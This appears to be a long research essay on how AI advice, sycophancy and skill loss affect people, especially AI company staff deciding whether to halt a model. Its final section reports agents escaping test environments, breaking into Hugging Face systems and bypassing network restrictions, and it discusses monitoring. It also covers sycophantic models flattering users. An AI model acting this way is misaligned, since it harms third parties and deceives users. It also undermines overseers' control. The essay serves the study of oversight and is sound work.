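*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get an AI system's answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the system was almost always wrong.

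Participants in experiment 1a could query the system live, and those in later experiments saw answers it had given earlier. In experiments 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In experiment 3, they saw a reminder of these payoffs before every question, and in experiment 4, the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

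| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people), unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people), unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people), unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
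| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available, people almost stopped declining to answer. Unpaid participants also got only a third as many questions right as they did without it, so they must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right, as the physicians in the dermatology study did. In Experiment 2, unpaid participants' confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Paid participants' confidence averaged 38 without AI and 74 with it.

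Payment helped somewhat. Among participants with access to the AI, those who were paid asked for its answer less often and got more questions right. But under that payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone with more than a 50% chance of being right. The figures for experiment 3 imply that paid participants lost about 3 cents each over the six questions without AI, and about 36 cents with it.

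Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that, because the advice was wrong, sensible delegation can't explain these results. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the system would fail, and it's reasonable to trust an assistant that is right about most things. Three newer models that the researchers checked often got all but the hardest question right. It remains untested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent with a mostly reliable assistant.

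Still, a safety lead may be in a similar position to these participants. The lead wants to know what a new model will do, which no existing text describes, and the assistant will probably give a fluent answer anyway. Declining to answer is also harder for the lead, because saying "I don't know" may delay a launch, while the participants lost nothing by declining.

However, the participants were members of the public answering film trivia. Safety researchers are used to asking what a test has failed to rule out, and they can check the logs. That habit might protect them, but these experiments can't show how much.

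### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

The three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, five machines make five parts in five minutes, and the solver must work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100. Participants could consult a chatbot, which followed hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each time with a short explanation.

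In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

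The term "surrender" overstates what the experiments can show. Across all three, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. But some participants may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. Others would have made the same mistake alone, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

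In another experiment, some participants earned a reward for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also solved more puzzles alone (64% compared with 42%) and more when the chatbot was set to be wrong (46% compared with 31%). Wrong advice lowered their success rate by about 19 percentage points relative to working alone, which is no smaller than the 12-point drop for the other participants.

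People who scored higher on a short reasoning test followed less of the wrong advice, while people who trusted AI more followed more of it. Safety staff would probably do well on the test, but their trust in AI is harder to guess.

### How assistants learn to agree

The chatbots in these experiments did not tailor their answers to what the user already thought. Ordinary assistants often do, partly because of how companies train them. People compare pairs of answers, a scoring model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly.

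A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. If people prefer the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time, an assistant trained only to maximize ratings should choose the agreeable one every time. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave an early account of this problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites that paper for the finding that models learn that agreement earns higher ratings. It also suggests other causes, such as that a model may treat a request for help with an idea as a request to confirm it.

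Users seem to reward agreement, but only up to a point. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people rated replies that took their side as 9–15% better in quality than replies that criticised them. But OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after complaints about flattery. And when Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made an already agreeable assistant more agreeable in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, users found it slightly less useful.

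Sycophancy remains common. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the study's 2025 preprint, so all the models are now old.

In more recent measurements, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 models the same questions about choices such as how much to save, each time stating which way the user was inclined. All 102, including Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra, gave more points for the user's inclination than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024. The imbalance was moderate, though. In full conversations with the assistant in their main experiment, 62% of the points favoured the user's side, and about three-quarters of the 102 models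 gave less one-sided opening replies than that assistant did. Nobody has published a similar measurement for questions about whether a model is safe to release.

### How agreement makes people surer

A person can become overconfident without being vain or careless. Batista and Griffiths show this with a well-known puzzle in which a player sees 2, 4, 6 and tries to work out the rule. In their version, the rule is that all three numbers are even. Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and asks for another example. The assistant offers 8, 10, 12.

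How much should that increase the player's confidence? Suppose the numbers go no higher than 20. There are then 1,000 possible sequences of three even numbers, and only 8 of them go up by two. If the assistant had drawn its example at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{8, 10, 12} \mid \text{up by two})}{p(\text{8, 10, 12} \mid \text{any even numbers})} = \frac{1/8}{1/1000} = 125$$

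would make this example very strong evidence for the guess. But if the assistant chose the example because it fitted the guess, it is no evidence at all. A perfectly rational player who doesn't know how the assistant chose will become almost certain of the wrong rule.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who saw three sequences and rated their confidence after each guess. Among those who worked with GPT-5.1 on its normal settings, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. More people in the random group left before giving a final rating, which may have distorted the change in confidence, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

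A safety lead could make the same mistake with transcripts. Suppose the lead suspects that a formatting fault explains the strange deception scores and asks the assistant for examples. The assistant finds ten genuine ones, but they don't show whether the fault explains the other 300 high scores. An experienced researcher would probably ask for a random sample, an option the participants in this five-minute puzzle didn't have.

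Cheng and colleagues studied something closer to a willingness to reconsider. In three experiments, 2,405 people either imagined being in a personal dispute or discussed a real one of their own with a chatbot. The replies they got either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. After discussing a real dispute, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people with the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

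Some participants read a reply labelled as human and others read the same reply labelled as AI. Those who saw the AI label trusted the reply less, but it influenced them just as much. So a general distrust of AI may offer little protection, particularly as participants often described the chatbot that took their side as objective.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure rather than flattery making them surer. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 3,285 people who discussed politics with chatbots, and found that agreeable chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, though, standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study. Deliberately flattering assistants clearly can harden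 opinions, but the evidence that ordinary ones do so is weaker.

### An executive and a safety lead ask about the same model

Suppose an executive who favours release asks an assistant whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable, while a safety lead who favours a halt asks whether the risks are too high. Both give the assistant the same test results, and each is 60% confident in their own view.

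The assistant gives each of them eight true points, five for the view implied by the question and three against it. The executive reads that the safeguards blocked nearly every attack and that rivals have already released similar models. The lead reads that testers had only a week and that the model may have recognised the tests. Suppose each point multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5. If both people take the points at face value, each one's odds become

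$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times 1.5^{5-3} \approx 3.4,$$

or a probability of 77%. The executive's estimate that release is acceptable has risen from 60% to 77%, while the lead's has fallen from 40% to 23%. They were 20 percentage points apart and are now 54 apart, though neither has learned anything false. Each also arrives at the meeting with what looks like an impartial analysis.

Sycophancy therefore strengthens whatever the user already wants, whether that is a release or a needless halt. The outcome can still favor one side, because the two sides don't have equal power. At OpenAI the safety group advises and the chief executive decides, so if both become more stubborn, the chief executive's view prevails.

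Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment is the best evidence against the idea that AI assistants make people too sure of themselves. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to an assistant for about three minutes. The assistant favoured their side, as assistants usually do. Yet the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions was about a fifth smaller among those who talked to the assistant than among those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to grow.

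Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people know assistants tend to agree with them and allow for it. In the example, an executive who expects the assistant to give five points for any view they hold and three against should learn nothing from getting that split. If the assistant instead gives four points for release and four against, the executive should move towards halting. If it gives the lead six points for a halt and two against, the lead should also move further towards halting.

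When the researchers told the assistant to be more supportive, the extra sycophancy removed the benefit, leaving the gap about the same as with no assistant.

The example therefore illustrates what can happen when people don't allow for sycophancy, not necessarily what usually happens. An executive with a launch at stake may be less willing to discount welcome arguments than an experiment participant deciding how much to invest. Even in this experiment, people who used the ordinary assistant became more confident that they had made the best decision. Some of that confidence was justified, since they also did better on questions with a right answer.

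### Deference and sycophancy are different problems

In the notation from the test for independence, deference means that the person's decision $D$ moves towards the assistant's lean $L$. When the assistant is sycophantic, $L$ itself moves towards the view $u$ that the user expressed, so the lean is really $L(u)$.

An experiment can easily detect deference but miss sycophancy, or the reverse. In the trial with 50 analysts, a coin flip decided which way the agent leaned, so its lean had no link to the user's opinion. The trial could therefore measure deference but not sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy by asking about the same decision twice, with opposite inclinations, and comparing the replies.

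The problems also affect different people. A lead who has no opinion yet is at risk of deferring to the assistant, while an executive who has wanted to release the model for weeks is more at risk from its sycophancy.

Both can happen in one conversation. Suppose a lead with no firm view types, "This is probably just a scoring bug, right?" The assistant agrees and gives five reasons, and the lead accepts them. The lead has deferred to an analysis based on their own passing remark. If the lead had typed "This looks worrying", the same assistant might have given five reasons to halt.

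An agreeable assistant might even help someone who wants to admit ignorance. If a lead writes that the evidence is too thin to justify continuing, it may well agree and help make the case. Participants in the film experiments had no such help, because the AI they consulted only gave them an answer. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a user starts from doubt.

It's also unclear whether people who use AI all day are better at allowing for its tendency to agree with them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the assistant narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits the idea that experience teaches people to discount flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that familiarity with AI gave no clear protection. Participants in both studies were members of the public, and a weekly user has far less experience with assistants than an engineer who works with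 one for most of the day.

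## Does judgment change over months of daily use?

Most experiments on deference and overconfidence last about an hour or less, so they can't show whether judgment erodes over months. A safety lead could check every answer carefully for a year and still become worse at reading logs without help. The lead could also slowly adopt the assistant's view of which risks matter. Studies lasting months have found mixed results on skill and fairly reassuring ones on opinion.

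### Doctors on days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from days without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

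The main weakness is that the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that the adjustments for age and sex did not cover.

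The detection rate on days when the AI was on fits this explanation. It was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI arrived, although that difference could be chance. AI usually raises detection in trials, so something other than lost skill may have lowered the rate on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because doctors who had got used to it did worse without it.

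A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the Norwegian rates below aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

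| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish drop may be temporary. But staff at AI companies are more like the Polish doctors, because they are still using their assistants when they decide whether to halt a model.

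The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. The AI didn't detectably change the experienced doctors' performance even while it was on, perhaps because they paid it little attention. Doctors who never relied on the AI would lose little when it was removed. The trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five percentage points in the experienced doctors' detection rate, which is close to the drop in the Polish study.

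*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. Those who started with high detection rates kept getting better at unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so AI may still have slowed their improvement. Together, these studies make the Polish result a reason to investigate rather than an established effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* also treats it as a signal rather than proof.

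### Programmers and lawyers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people whose work is closer to that of an AI company's staff. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar code library. A random half could ask GPT-4o for help, including for complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group that had access to AI during the tasks scored 4.15 points lower on average and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

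Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Twelve of them relied on it to write or debug their code, and the average scores for the different versions of this approach ranged from 24% to 39%. Another 12 asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their averages ranged from 65% to 86%. But people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious programmers who would have done well anyway.

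This experiment measured how well people learned something new in under an hour, not whether they lost a skill they already had. It still matters for stop decisions, because safety staff often have to use new test software and may never learn how that software works if they let an assistant handle it.

Later studies report similar effects. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students did programming tasks with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those with it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which do more of the work than a chatbot, also improve productivity but harm understanding.

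In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), working developers described a similar change. They said that with AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do, but found and fixed bugs about as often as before. If they are right, a manager who counted fixed bugs would see no change, even though the developers understood less of the code.

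The best evidence against general erosion comes from a trial in which the economist David Autor and colleagues gave a random group of patent lawyers access to an AI tool for three months. The trial involved 133 lawyers at 11 US firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. In a final task without AI, the lawyers who had been given the tool did better than the others by 0.32 standard deviations, which puts their average ahead of about 63% of the control group. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the raters didn't know who had used AI, and the planned tasks included critiquing existing drafts, which is fairly close to reviewing a safety report.

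However, Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that only the senior lawyers outperformed their control group without AI. The juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did either poor or good work, perhaps because some learned from the tool while others relied on it instead of learning.

Yao found a related difference between ordinary and elite users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, in a study of 10,419 users between 2018 and 2025. Yao looked for signs in practice records that suggested AI use, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Ordinary users with stronger signs improved slightly more slowly, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, Yao found no significant link between these signs and improvement. Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and a talented programmer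 would also solve more problems at the first attempt.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a much larger study, which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The students weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other differences may explain part of this. They were also still learning the basics, unlike trained staff.

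Evidence about critical thinking at work is weaker still. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of their AI use. People reported less critical thinking if they were more confident in the AI, and more if they were more confident in themselves. But the survey relied on self-reports collected only once, so it can't show that anyone's thinking got worse over time.

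Across these studies, people who were already skilled mostly kept their skills, with the Polish doctors as the main exception. People still learning were at more risk.

### The paradox of supervision

In a 2025 study of its own staff, Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude may cause those skills to fade. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who monitor automated industrial plants. Once a machine does the routine work, operators step in only when something unusual happens. Those situations demand the most skill, but the operators have had little recent practice.

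Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, while their successors would not. The results for junior lawyers suggest that AI companies could face the same problem. A safety lead who spent years debugging models before coding agents existed may retain what they learned for a long time, but someone who joined in 2026 may never learn it. The company's ability to judge its models could then decline as experienced staff leave, even if no individual's judgment gets worse.

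Evidence from aviation suggests that the skills used in a stop decision may be among the more fragile. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A safety lead needs all three abilities to decide whether to stop an AI system.

Reading raw logs also takes patience, and a lead who gives up partway will miss whatever is in the rest. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 10 to 15 minutes on arithmetic or reading problems did worse and gave up more often once they lost it than people who had never had it. Nobody knows whether daily use makes this effect stronger or people adapt.

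To notice that a result is odd, staff need to have seen many normal ones. The colonoscopy studies come closest to measuring this, since the doctors had to spot something unusual among many ordinary images. If an assistant reads all the routine transcripts and passes on only the strange ones, staff see fewer normal transcripts to compare them with. Staff also need to know how the system is built to guess whether an odd score comes from the model or from the test. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results are most relevant to that knowledge, along with the fact that Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code.

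Some engineers accept that they are losing skills and think the trade is worth it. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, a reply to Shen and Tamkin, Goedecke agrees that an engineer who delegates a task learns much less from it, but argues that companies pay engineers to deliver working software and that faster work brings more chances to learn. Goedecke imagines someone who learns only 75% as much from each task. That person would have to complete a third more tasks to learn as much as before, and would learn 50% more by completing twice as many. Goedecke doubts, though, that anything can really replace working painstakingly through the code by hand.

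For most engineering work, this is a reasonable position. If the AI reliably fixes bugs, it hardly matters that people have become slower at fixing them. A stop decision is different because the person making it has to judge whether the AI is reliable. Yao similarly argues that losing expertise in general looks harmless only as long as the AI is always available and reliable.

Engineers could also reply that lost skills would soon return with practice. The Norwegian trial is compatible with that, and people often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. A committee that spends weeks on a release might have time to relearn, but an on-call engineer with 30 minutes to clear an alarm would not.

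A company might be slow to notice that its staff's judgment has eroded. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing measures of AI adoption mostly record how people use the skills they already have, and provide little evidence of whether they are forming new ones. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves large-scale erosion.

### Managers who have to defend their decisions

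Executives rarely read logs or debug code, so a loss of technical skill may affect their work less. They mostly need a sense of what deserves attention and whom to ask. A model published online in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026 concerns this kind of practical wisdom. *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes two ways generative AI could affect it.

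In one scenario, a manager under time pressure takes the AI's quick recommendation and moves on. If this happens often, the manager gathers less first-hand information, consults fewer colleagues and gets less practice at working through uncertainty, so their judgment weakens. In another, the manager knows that colleagues, customers or a regulator will demand a justification, so they have reason to question the AI's answer, compare it with direct evidence and work out what it can't explain. Doing this strengthens their judgment.

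Nobody has tested this theory on managers, but it is still useful because both conditions exist at AI companies. Launch deadlines create time pressure. Accountability exists too, for example in OpenAI's policy of documenting its reasons when it accepts a risk.

Having to justify a decision is a weaker safeguard when an AI can also write the justification. Most of the analysts in the farming trial justified their decisions with the agent's arguments. An executive could likewise satisfy the board by reciting the assistant's memo in defense of a release. Having to defend a decision probably strengthens judgment only when the questions go beyond the memo, such as which evidence the executive checked personally and which alternatives they rejected.

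### Slow persuasion and open argument

Even if staff kept all their skills, months of conversation with an assistant could change their opinions. An assistant that often mentioned the downsides of delay might make a safety lead less inclined to halt anything. In the best test of this idea so far, opinions drifted very little.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a specially built chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants got a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For eight weeks, it made these arguments whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued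 against their view.

The researchers then estimated that eight weeks of covert argument would shift support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in a yes-or-no vote, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

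One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never encountered the topic. Rarity doesn't explain everything, though, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people the covert arguments reached changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade people only weakly.

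Staff at AI companies would give an assistant many more openings, because they discuss AI models with it all day. In the experiment, people whose conversations offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest. But the people with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations each, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer who might have hundreds. Safety staff's views should also be harder to shift, because they have thought hard about the risks of AI, while the participants had no professional stake in basic income.

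People may come to trust an assistant more even when their opinions stay the same. During the four weeks before the covert arguments began, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The rise is small, and there was no comparison group. But someone who trusts an assistant slightly more each month may check it less.

For a stop decision, the result for open argument is more worrying. The memo in the hypothetical case argues explicitly for continuing, and the lead reads it just before deciding, so it is more like the single conversation than the eight weeks of hints. The 21-point change probably overstates the memo's likely effect on a specialist, since Velez and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have firm views and measured the change straight after the conversation.

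None of this is evidence against skill loss, which doesn't depend on persuasion. The chatbot had no chance to persuade the participants who never encountered the topic, but an engineer who lets an assistant do all the debugging loses practice even if the assistant never expresses an opinion. After a year, the engineer might hold the same views about when to halt a model but be less able to tell from the logs that it should be halted.

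## What do actual decisions to stop, or not to stop, show?

Lost skills and opinions borrowed from AI assistants matter most if they change what staff do when a real model misbehaves. OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several decisions from 2025 and 2026 about whether to stop a model. The accounts are fairly clear about what staff knew and did, but rarely show whether anyone asked an AI assistant for advice.

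### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, over 24–25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

Before the release, staff ran automated tests, tried the model by hand and gave it to a small number of users. The test scores generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. But some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

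OpenAI then had to decide whether these impressions alone were reason enough to withhold the update. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours and finished about five days after the release began. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

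OpenAI doesn't mention any assistant that advised staff to release the update, but the model's answers helped produce the evidence for releasing it. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers, and then treated users' approval as a reason to release it. Flattery helps a model do well in that kind of trial. The people who approved the release could have been misled this way without ever opening ChatGPT, like the executive who reads every safety report on paper.

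The testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, so human judgment was still working at that stage. It's less clear whether their unease should have been enough to stop the release, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out fine. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Then only 23% of the updates that worry them are bad. Even so, OpenAI should hold back a worrying update if a bad release does more than about 3.4 times as much damage as a needless delay. That condition seems easy to meet when the delay is a week of extra testing. OpenAI came to a similar view and committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good.

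### OpenAI's decisions in summer 2026

In summer 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests went beyond their permitted environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, along with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they date the main decisions:

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
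|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not learn of the message board's existence |
| 27 June | An alert led on-call staff to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using the message board | They advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | A service that the agents had been misusing had crashed, and staff found signs of a serious break-in | They took the service offline |
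| 7 July | Engineers had rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they knew about | They resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert revealed suspicious activity | Staff investigated |
| 20 July | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face break-in | Staff contained the activity and blocked the evaluation from running |

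The break-in at Hugging Face happened between 11 and 13 July. The on-call staff might have prevented it by stopping the run on 27 June. OpenAI did stop these tests for about two days in July, fixed the faults it had found and started again. But the agents were back on the internet within a day or so, which suggests that a stop only helps if people use the time to find out what went wrong.

Staff took longer to stop the main model than to decide to stop it. They reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving its family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more snapshot.

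OpenAI then made much larger decisions to stop. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold, as it announced on 18 August. That run was still on hold eight days later. Separately, because it was unsure how well its Astra model could hack, OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Staff were willing to act while uncertain, which the experiments on overconfidence suggest AI can discourage. OpenAI released Astra within a month, after further testing and work on safeguards.

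### Why did the run continue on 27 June?

The public record doesn't show whether AI advice influenced the decision on 27 June, because OpenAI hasn't published the on-call staff's reasons or said what they consulted. A commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, criticises the technical report for leaving out employees' reasoning. The outside investigation doesn't supply that reasoning either. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, but they were there to understand the models' behaviour.

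One of several ordinary explanations that could account for the decision is that staff lacked information. This fits the decision to resume on 7 July, since the leaders in charge didn't know that agents in separate tests had been sharing what they learned. They could reasonably have thought they were dealing with a fault in one piece of software. It fits 27 June less well. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. They had the crucial fact but seem not to have recognised how serious it was.

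They may have thought the behaviour was normal for this kind of test. The agents' task was to hack software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what they could do, so an alert about hacking would hardly be surprising. The agents also had a strong reason to look for shortcuts, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. If 99 out of 100 alerts from such tests come from agents doing roughly what they were told, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 99 times out of 100.

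This seems the best explanation for 27 June, although no responder has publicly confirmed it. It resembles the approval fatigue among Anthropic's testers. People can get used to strange behaviour without an AI assistant, but an assistant could make the problem worse. If an engineer asked whether scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, a truthful answer would be yes, and the engineer might not think to ask whether agents in separate tests normally left each other messages.

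The expense and delay of stopping are a weaker explanation. Stopping one evaluation would have disrupted research much less than the later pause, which OpenAI says brought "great cost and delays". The company accepted that larger disruption once it had clear evidence of harm and the incident was public. Even a small disruption might still discourage an on-call engineer, who would have to interrupt colleagues' work and might then have to explain a false alarm.

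Loyalty could have the same effect, if staff didn't want to slow down their team or send bad news to their managers. That would explain why the warning from late May didn't reach the leaders handling the incident in July. But staff may not have known whom to tell. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

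OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the shorter account that they "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admits a mistake in judgment or procedure as well as a missed opportunity.

More AI monitoring might have helped. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though this may be generous because OpenAI had improved them after learning what to look for. Still, a monitor that interpreted the agents' behaviour for the on-call staff might have made it easier for them to see that the behaviour was important.

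The next incident after OpenAI introduced its new procedures came on 20 September, when an agent in a training environment got around its network restrictions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than the one in July, but announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its latest models and would not restart the affected run. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months.

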